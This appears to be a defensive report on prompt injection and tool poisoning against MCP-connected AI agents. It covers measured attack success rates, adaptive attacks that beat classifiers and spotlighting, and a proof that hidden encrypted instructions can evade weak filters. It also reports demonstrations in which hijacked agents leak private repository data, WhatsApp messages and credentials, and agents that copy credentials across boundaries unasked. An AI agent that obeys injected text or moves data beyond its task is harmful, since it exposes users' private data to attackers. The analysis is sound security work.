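Some runs counted as successes even though no secret was stolen. The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In another 1,067, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the request but could not pass it on. A real attacker's tool could have sent the data, so 2.8% probably understates the risk in these scenarios.

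Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for malicious content. But attacks succeeded less often against Pydantic AI than against most of the others, at 16.6%, because it refused to load two tools with the same name. This blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. A simple check on form can therefore prevent some poisoning, although this one doesn't stop a malicious tool with a unique name.

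The researchers also built a scanner that looked for typical instruction patterns, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. In the other 25, the instruction was either outside the description or worded in a way the scanner didn't detect. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine contained instructions to use a different tool in certain situations, which is useful advice. Tool descriptions, like support tickets, contain legitimate instructions, so a scanner can't reject every description that contains one.

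Changes are easier to detect. Shaikh and Montaruli propose that a framework store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each tool's description when it first loads the tool, and raise an alert if the description later changes. They didn't measure how well this works, but it should catch a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration without interpreting the text. It wouldn't help with a description that was malicious from the start.

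## How well filters that judge meaning hold up

The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built missed some malicious instructions because of their wording. A better filter would respond to the meaning of an instruction, however the attacker phrases it. Developers can run a classifier over incoming text, mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, or train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Each method stops many attacks. But in 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence got past all twelve they tested, and even the most resistant models of 2026 sometimes fail.

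### Classifiers, spotlighting and instruction ranking

A classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the agent's own, that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on harmless text and known injections, then run it on what enters the agent's model or on what comes out. When a support ticket arrives, the classifier scores it, and the system withholds the ticket if the score passes a threshold. A classifier is easy to add because the agent's own model doesn't have to change. The developer has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one also blocks more harmless tickets.

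Spotlighting, the marking that Microsoft applied to some of its Azure DevOps tools, relies on the developer's instruction to treat the marked text as data. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Both add little overhead, but they work only if the model follows the developer's instruction rather than an attacker's instruction inside the untrusted text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also hardens its system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and uses a product called Prompt Shields.

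Instruction ranking trains the model to make the distinction. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests, with text returned by tools ranked lowest. Training includes examples where these sources conflict, such as when a user requests a summary of a ticket that contains an instruction to export data. The model is rewarded for finishing the summary and ignoring the instruction in the ticket. This makes it more likely to handle unfamiliar conflicts the same way, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

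OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red learns to find successful prompt injections while other models learn to resist them and still finish their tasks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. One type of attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

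Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many tests of these defences replay a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can do well on such a test because its developers used similar attacks to build it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and revises it after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this adaptation makes.

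Ten of the twelve defences addressed prompt injection, and the other two addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The injection defences included spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, four classifiers and two methods that train a model on examples of attacks. Another, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the instruction to make them probably came from the untrusted text.

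For most of the injection defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks and meets injected instructions in the results of its tool calls. They chose 80 scenarios involving Slack messages, travel bookings and workplace documents. An automated search wrote an injection, observed what the agent did and revised the text, with up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

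| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

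PIGuard and MELON blocked every fixed attack, but the search beat them in most scenarios. Where it succeeded, its first success came after a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

Training against known attacks gave no better protection. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, 5% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that work, generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped, but protected only against the types of attack used. GPT-Red's training follows the same principle, which may partly explain why newer OpenAI models do better.

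Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about how the defence worked and in 95% with its full design.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in each. Most individual submissions failed. For example, fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting.

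These conditions favoured the attacker. The search received each classifier's score and verdict, and participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who sends a ticket to a company's support address usually sees none of this. The models also date from 2025, and GPT-5 Mini was already harder to attack than the others. The search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and in 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, and they conclude that prompting defences such as spotlighting add no robustness. However, the GPT-5 Mini result suggests that these defences may slow an attacker down on some models.

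### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker had a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser extension, and describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

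In practice, repeated attacks aren't fully independent. In a November 2025 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

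One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune and that each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of tasks, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Measuring success rates at several attempt counts is therefore more informative than extrapolating from a single rate.

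Persistence can also change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that, in a test of 15 models, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits for one message to nearly 25% over a conversation, while the rate against Amazon's Nova models fell. Cisco tested hostile users, not injected text, so its rates don't apply directly to an agent reading a ticket.

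### Measurements of 2026 models

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a July 2026 comparison that uses a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection and includes the number of attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
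| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt at the same test, the rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and improved to 0.2% for Opus 5. Anthropic published these results in its own system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

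OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better at first sight. Help Net Security reports that the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. If the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test were independent, a 20% rate would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt, thirty times the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of that gap probably comes from how the attacks reach the model. A direct injection arrives in the conversation itself, while an indirect one arrives in something the agent reads during a task. An agent that reads email and tickets is exposed mainly to the indirect kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks through tools and external content. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for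 a newer model as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. If the second score refers to single attempts, roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeds.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's working environment. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts reached 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company can't assume that a good score for a coding assistant will apply to an agent that works across its email and databases.

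Safeguards reduced successful attacks much more for a later model in a web browser. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's coverage of the May 2026 system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

A system can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one designed specifically for it. Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), Anthropic hired an outside firm to test Auto Mode's resistance to injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack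 specifically for Auto Mode, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

Both results can be correct. When *n* independent trials produce no successes, the upper limit of the true success rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials that limit is 0.4%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about one in three. But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. More importantly, this calculation covers only attacks like those in the sample. Rehberger's attack was different, so more runs of the original scenarios would not have revealed it.

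His attack also didn't ask the model to do anything harmful, so a classifier looking for malicious instructions would have had little to flag. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats malicious data as a separate route of attack for a similar reason. For example, an attacker can supply a false value for a financial calculation without including any instruction.

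Few outside tests cover the kind of work that connected agents do. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, covers long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

### A proof about filters weaker than the model

Measured failures don't rule out a much better filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, there are models that no fast external filter can protect.

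The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and can't speed this up by using more computers. The creator can use the primes to shrink the exponent and skip most of the work.

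As a small example, let *n* = 5 × 11 = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring *r* ten times, taking the remainder after division by 55 each time, gives 16. The creator, who knows the primes, can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 40, which is 24. Dividing 2²⁴ by 55 also leaves a remainder of 16. This shortcut saves little work here, but if *t* were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the creator's exponent would still be below 40.

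In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in ordinary-looking text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing at random among likely words, so the attacker can hide a message by letting it determine those choices. The target model recovers the message from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell the text from an innocent prompt.

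The result rests on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its internal workings. This is realistic for many classifiers. One version of PromptGuard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 1/800 as many as the Llama model in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.
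- The target model behaves in the way the proof needs, by looking for hidden puzzles and obeying what it finds.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to real products. Ball and colleagues show that such a model can exist, but they don't show that commercial models behave this way. They acknowledge that their example may be contrived, but argue that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They also prove versions of the theorem that cover more powerful filters, but in those the model actively cooperates with the attacker.

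The paper is about users who seek harmful answers, but its proof requires only that a weak filter checks text before a stronger model acts on it, no matter who wrote the text. The result therefore appears to also cover injected text, such as text in a support ticket that passes through a classifier.

A second theorem, on filters that check a model's output, is less relevant to many agents because it applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Tool calls are often easier to judge. For example, a fixed rule can check whether an email is going outside the company, even if no filter can determine why the agent is sending it.

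The theorem rules out a general guarantee from small external filters, but it doesn't predict how often a particular filter will fail. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded without cryptography.

### What a lower success rate buys

Lowering an attack's success rate means the attacker has to try more times. At 1% per independent attempt, one success takes 100 attempts on average, and at 0.2% it takes 500. That is a serious obstacle for someone who has to submit a plausible pull request each time. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection, and advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

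The benefit is smaller when an attacker can spread attempts across many targets. If someone sends the same email to 10,000 companies and each company's agent reads it once, no company sees repeated attempts, but a 0.2% success rate still produces about 20 successful attacks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component. It also states that attackers have kept succeeding without much extra effort. That fits the 2025 results better than the latest ones, since a tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that some models now take considerably more work to attack. Rehberger's result is a reason not to rely too heavily on that difference.

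The case against using a model as the only boundary holds even if the conjecture is false, as long as one failure could do serious harm and nobody can show that the failure rate is zero. A 2% chance of a badly worded draft may be acceptable if an employee reads every draft before it goes out, but a 2% chance of exporting the whole customer database probably isn't. David C advises developers to rely more on safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and to reconsider using a language model at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

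Nasr and colleagues left out of their automated tests the defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that an injection can't add a new step. They did so because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but they note that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

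## How one agent joins networks that were kept apart

When a filter misses an injected instruction, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Network isolation is the usual way to limit that reach. Errico and colleagues claim that an agent bridges network boundaries, which is easier to check with a graph.

### Twenty routes between five services

Connected services can be drawn as a graph in which each service is a point and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever data can pass that way. Isolating one service from another means that no chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. A firewall maintains this isolation by refusing connections.

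The product manager in Errico and colleagues' example uses a data warehouse, the issue trackers Linear and Jira, email and a customer support system. If the company allows no connections between them, the graph has five points and no arrows. A support ticket then can't affect the warehouse, and warehouse data can't end up in an email.

The product manager then connects an agent that can read from and write to all five services. Data can now pass through the agent from any service to any other, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 one-way routes. Each direction counts separately because an instruction can travel from support to the warehouse and stolen data can travel back.

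With *n* services there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes, so a sixth service would raise the total from 20 to 30. Giving the agent read-only access to the warehouse removes the four routes that end there, leaving 16. The four routes out of the warehouse, which are the ones a data thief would want, remain open.

The firewall has not failed, because the company authorised every connection the agent makes. The argument for the limit of isolation has four premises:

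1. A firewall decides whether two machines may connect.
2. The agent has permission to connect to each service.
3. The host puts text from all the services into one input, and the model writes its next tool call from that input.
4. The firewall doesn't compare what the agent receives over one connection with what it sends over another.

If all four conditions hold, text from a support ticket can shape a warehouse query, and the query's result can go into an email, even though the firewall still blocks every direct connection between the services. According to the NSA, MCP servers with no direct connection can likewise be exposed to information that the client shares freely among them.

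Older software can have the same graph, such as the integration servers many companies run to copy data between systems. But a developer decides in advance which fields an integration server copies and where they go, and a reviewer can check that list. An agent's model makes those choices during the task, and text from any of the five services can influence them.

### Credentials that cross without an attacker

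The graph shows only where data can go. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured where data went when agents did ordinary work. They connected each agent to eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, a browser and a command line, and planted fake credentials in the data. They searched the agent's later tool calls for copies of those credentials. None of the servers was malicious, and nobody injected any instructions.

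Some tasks, such as moving a whole project to a new folder, required the agent to copy credentials, and the researchers counted these separately. Their main measure covers tasks where the agent could have left the credentials out, such as writing a summary, a report or a script. Credentials crossed a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending on the model. The rate varied more by route than by model. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0% on one kind of route to 74.4% on another, and leaks were concentrated in tasks that took data from a browser.

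The researchers designed the tasks around sensitive data, so these rates don't describe office work in general. Some of the boundaries separated folders or tools rather than networks. But the results support the third premise, that a model often carries information it has read in one place into what it writes in another, even when the task doesn't call for it.

In tests on three models, clear instructions reduced the problem to a rate of 0.3% at best, with the agent still completing about 80% of its tasks. General reminders to be careful helped much less. Instructions may be enough to prevent careless copying, but an attacker can also give the agent instructions.

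### The lethal trifecta as a path

An attacker needs more than a route between two services to steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. On the graph, these form a path from a place where the attacker can write, through the agent to private data, and out to a place where the attacker can read. The agent has to read the attacker's instruction before it sends the data out, but it may already have the private data in its context by then.

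For the product manager's agent, assume that customers can't use the company's issue trackers:

| Service | Can an outsider write there? | Does it hold private data? | Can an outsider read what the agent sends there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data warehouse | No | Yes | No |
| Linear | No | Yes | No |
| Jira | No | Yes | No |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer support | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Connecting the warehouse to an agent that already handles tickets exposes everything the agent is allowed to read there, because a malicious ticket can make the agent query the warehouse and put the answer in its reply. Someone who reviewed the warehouse connection alone would find little wrong with it, since no outsider can read from the warehouse or write to it directly.

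Giving an agent access to email is dangerous even if it connects to no other service. In Willison's example, an attacker sends a message asking an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker. Keeping email apart from the other four services would not prevent this.

Three servers that each have only one of the parts can also complete the path together. One fetches web pages, another reads local files and a third only sends messages. The first has no private data to steal, the second can't contact anyone, and the third receives no untrusted text. Each could pass its own security review, and the danger appears only when a user connects all three to one agent.

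Willison mainly criticizes MCP for encouraging users to make such combinations. A vendor that sells a complete assistant can find a dangerous path and close it for every customer, but no vendor is responsible for a combination that a user assembled from several vendors' tools.

### How often real tools combine

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how many public MCP tools could be part of such a path. They collected 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from three public directories. With help from a language model that read the descriptions, they picked out 5,666 tools that looked able to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. They then ran the candidates in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and three people checked the results.

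Of all the tools, 1,062 (8.7%) were confirmed to have at least one of three abilities. 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, and a few could do more than one of these. In all, 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, but only two servers offered all three abilities.

The confirmed figures are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain credentials for outside services, and others needed complex environments or didn't run reliably. The study also counted a tool as outgoing only if it could send or publish text. Willison's wider definition would include some tools that fetch web pages, because an agent can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it.

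Only two servers, 0.15% of the sample, cover all three roles alone, but combining servers quickly raises the chance of a complete set. Zhao and colleagues found that about 9.4% of servers can bring in text, 11.4% can read private data and 7.1% can send data out. If a user picked five servers at random, there would be 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to assign the three roles to different servers, so the chance of a complete set would be about 60 × 0.094 × 0.114 × 0.071, or 4.6%. For ten servers, a fuller calculation that avoids double counting gives about 21%. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who wants an office assistant will probably choose email, files and web search, which together cover all three roles.

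Zhao and colleagues also tested whether complete sets of tools could leak data. They built ten chains of three tools, nine of them across different servers, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic execution. An ordinary request led the agent to a page or an email containing malicious instructions. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to combine tools that have little to do with each other.

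Results depended heavily on the model. On one chain, which read a web page, opened a local file and sent an email, the researchers tried three wordings in five applications, five times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 75 attempts, while most attempts succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wordings were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt do much better. The results show that a complete path is common and often usable, but they don't show that every agent with one will leak.

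### One GitHub login, public and private repositories

An attack path can lie entirely within a single service. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), published by Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, describes a demonstration against GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration's user owned a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the researchers opened one containing malicious instructions.

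The user asked an agent in Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a new pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The graph shows this if each repository is drawn as its own point. An arrow leads from a private repository to a public one only when an agent can read the first and write to the second. As with the two projects in the Azure DevOps case, only the service's own permissions separate the repositories, and the user's login had permission for both.

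Separation inside a service also depends on the service's own code. Li and colleagues cite a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service. The flaw exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations without any injected instruction.

Invariant Labs argues that the GitHub leak was not a flaw in the MCP server's code and that GitHub could not fix it alone. The NSA instead attributes the leak to malicious or compromised tools with blanket access. The access was too broad, but the tools in the demonstration were trustworthy. Only the GitHub issue was malicious, so an organisation that carefully vetted its MCP servers would still have been exposed.

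By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, which gives them a chance to stop the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow calls and then stop watching. Invariant Labs doesn't give a success rate, and newer models are harder to redirect than the 2025 model it used.

One of its proposed remedies is a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. A component outside the model checks the repository named in each call and refuses the call if it differs from the one used earlier in the session. This blocks the path without judging the meaning of any text. However, it also prevents the agent from doing work that spans two repositories, such as changing a shared library and then updating the program that uses it.

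In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server now scans what agents send to public repositories and, by default, blocks a call if it finds an exposed secret, such as a credential. This helps keep passwords from leaking, but the scanner would presumably let a salary or a travel plan through.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode for public repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent in this mode sees only issues, comments and similar items from people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. Lockdown would have kept a stranger's issue away from the agent. It would also hide the public's genuine bug reports from the agent, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who has push access or has taken over the account of someone who does.

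### Two servers joined only by their client

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the untrusted text was a malicious server's tool description. That server and the trusted WhatsApp server shared only the client application. A firewall rule blocking connections between them would not have stopped the attack, because it used no such connection. According to Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the attack also sidestepped WhatsApp's encryption. Encryption protects messages in transit between users, but an agent that reads messages for its owner sees them after decryption.

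Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* attributes the leak to a poisoned tool combined with unrestricted network access. It adds that the stolen data left through WhatsApp itself, which weakens the case for blaming network access. Stricter network restrictions would help if the untrusted server tried to send the data to its own address, but they couldn't block the route through WhatsApp without also stopping the user from sending messages.

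### What an egress allowlist checks

An egress allowlist limits where an agent can send data. The malicious ticket described by Errico and colleagues told the agent to upload logs to an outside address. If that address isn't on the list, the upload fails even if the ticket has completely misled the model. The attacker then has to get the data out through a service that the organisation already uses.

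Many of the services an agent connects to are open to outsiders. A network rule that permits GitHub allows the agent to post either a harmless comment or a confidential page there, because the destination is the same. To obtain the confidential page, an attacker only needs to be able to read what the agent posts.

Errico and colleagues mention a real attack that shows the same weakness. An unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, secretly blind-copied the attackers on every email it sent. A blind copy goes out through the same mail service as the original, so an allowlist that permitted Postmark would presumably have permitted the theft too.

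A service the agent is permitted to use can also pass data on to others. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a leak through Anthropic's MCP server for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Even when the agent posted only to a private channel, Slack could visit a link in the message to prepare a preview. If the link contained private data, the visit sent that data to whoever ran the linked site. Because Slack made the visit, a list of the agent's permitted destinations would not have covered it. Anthropic no longer maintains this server.

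Traffic that administrators consider routine can also carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a demonstration in which a hidden instruction led Claude Code to send credentials out in a DNS query, the lookup that turns a site's name into a network address. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had allowed the command used in the demonstration to run without approval.

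An organisation can narrow the allowlist. The outgoing proxy that the NSA recommends could let an agent read from GitHub but not write to it. This would have blocked the public pull request in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but it would also block legitimate ones. The NSA also suggests data loss prevention, which goes beyond an allowlist by checking the content of outgoing traffic as well as its destination. It therefore has some of the same problems as text filters.

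When one company controls the whole product, it can prevent data theft by removing the agent's means of sending data out. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in June 2025 that let attackers use hidden prompts to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out sensitive data. Willison includes it in a long list of similar attacks and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The models could still misread data as instructions, but the attacker no longer received anything. A user who adds a new MCP server to an agent may give it another way to send data out, one that no vendor has examined.

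### Whether the network is the right place for enforcement

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) that the network is the natural place to enforce security rules for agents, which looks like a direct objection to this section's argument. An injected instruction can mislead an agent, so the agent can't be trusted to block its own leaks. A component outside the agent can enforce a rule regardless of what the model has read.

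The end-to-end argument, a principle of network design, is often summarised as a reason to keep networks simple. On one reading, it recommends leaving a job to the endpoints only if they can do it completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate does not meet this condition.

One design puts a separate program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. The sidecar intercepts every tool call, message and request, and allows it, refuses it, removes part of it or asks a person. A control plane that the agents can't reach sends the rules to the sidecars. By default, an agent can't send a user's data anywhere. For each task, it receives a narrow permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. An agent might be allowed to send medical details to a health app but not to a restaurant-booking service, even if it can connect to both.

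This is consistent with Errico and colleagues' claim about network isolation. Tran and colleagues say that a rule about connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. Their sidecar needs information about the sender, the recipient, the task and the sensitivity of the data, which an ordinary firewall rule doesn't include. In practice, the sidecar is a gateway for an agent's actions, built on networking principles. Both groups agree that a simple connectivity check is not enough and that the fuller check should happen outside the model.

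It is less clear how well the sidecar can judge a transfer. Some rules are exact, such as one that bars a named tool from a named address. For other decisions, the design relies on a second engine that considers the user's intent and the context of the task. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get a forbidden transfer approved by manipulating the context the agent supplies. If a language model makes the judgement, it can also make mistakes, although it is harder for an attacker to reach because it runs outside the agent.

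The proposal also covers only what an agent sends, not what it receives, and it cannot control data that has left the organisation. Exact rules suit workflows that administrators know in advance, but agents may start using new tools during a task. Tran and colleagues present a reference design and report no tests of it, so their paper is more useful for deciding where to put the controls than for estimating how much they would prevent.

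### Giving each segment its own agent

An organisation could instead split the services between two agents, for example by giving one the warehouse, Linear and Jira, and the other email and customer support. The first agent has 3 × 2 = 6 routes and the second has 2 × 1 = 2, so the total falls from 20 to 8. A malicious support ticket can no longer reach the warehouse, because the agent that reads support tickets has no connection to it.

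The NSA similarly recommends dividing tools by the sensitivity of their data. Public tools handle public data, such as the weather, while the organisation separately controls access to tools that handle health or financial records. This is probably the strongest use of isolation for agents, since it still works when an injection succeeds. The best place to divide depends on how much risk each path between services carries. Separating the data warehouse from email removes a way to steal data. Separating Linear from Jira would also remove routes, but it would reduce the risk only a little.

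Dividing the services among agents doesn't make each group safe. The agent with email and support still has a complete path to any private data in those two services. In the GitHub case, the whole path was inside one service, so access would have to be divided by repository, as in Invariant Labs' rule.

Using two agents also makes it harder for the product manager to ask questions that span all five services, which is one reason to connect them. To find out whether the customers who complain most also use the product most, for example, a person has to carry the answer from one agent to the other. That person may notice a strange request, but may also paste text containing an injected instruction without reading it closely.

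Letting the two agents exchange messages saves this work but also restores the routes. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an October 2026 Russian news report whose title means "AI agents can pass each other malicious commands through MCP", describes attacks of this kind demonstrated by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. He tested systems connected with organizations including Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US federal government. One agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it to a second as an ordinary task. The second agent trusts the first and carries out the task, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. In some cases this led a server to send requests to internal services that outsiders couldn't reach.

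Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting, while Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. In the graph, an arrow between two agents links everything connected to one agent with everything connected to the other.

As with tool inputs, the risk depends on whether the agents can send each other free text or only choices from a fixed list. Two agents limited to a fixed list are therefore much better separated than two that exchange free text, even if the firewall permits the same connection between them.

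Shared memory can join sessions that never run at the same time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let an attacker use an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server. A company that runs separate sessions for tickets and for warehouse work should therefore check that the sessions share neither tools nor memory.

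### What isolation still prevents

Isolation still protects services that the agent doesn't need and can't reach, directly or through another service. Disconnecting one of the product manager's five services from the agent cuts the routes from 20 to 12. This protection doesn't depend on the model, so disconnecting an unused server is one of the simplest improvements.

Isolation also limits the damage from compromised software. Errico and colleagues cite a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. An attacker who can do this doesn't have to persuade a model. Code running in a container can reach only the files and networks the container permits. The NSA recommends denying MCP processes access to sensitive files and internal networks they don't need, so that someone who breaks into one process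 can't move on to others.

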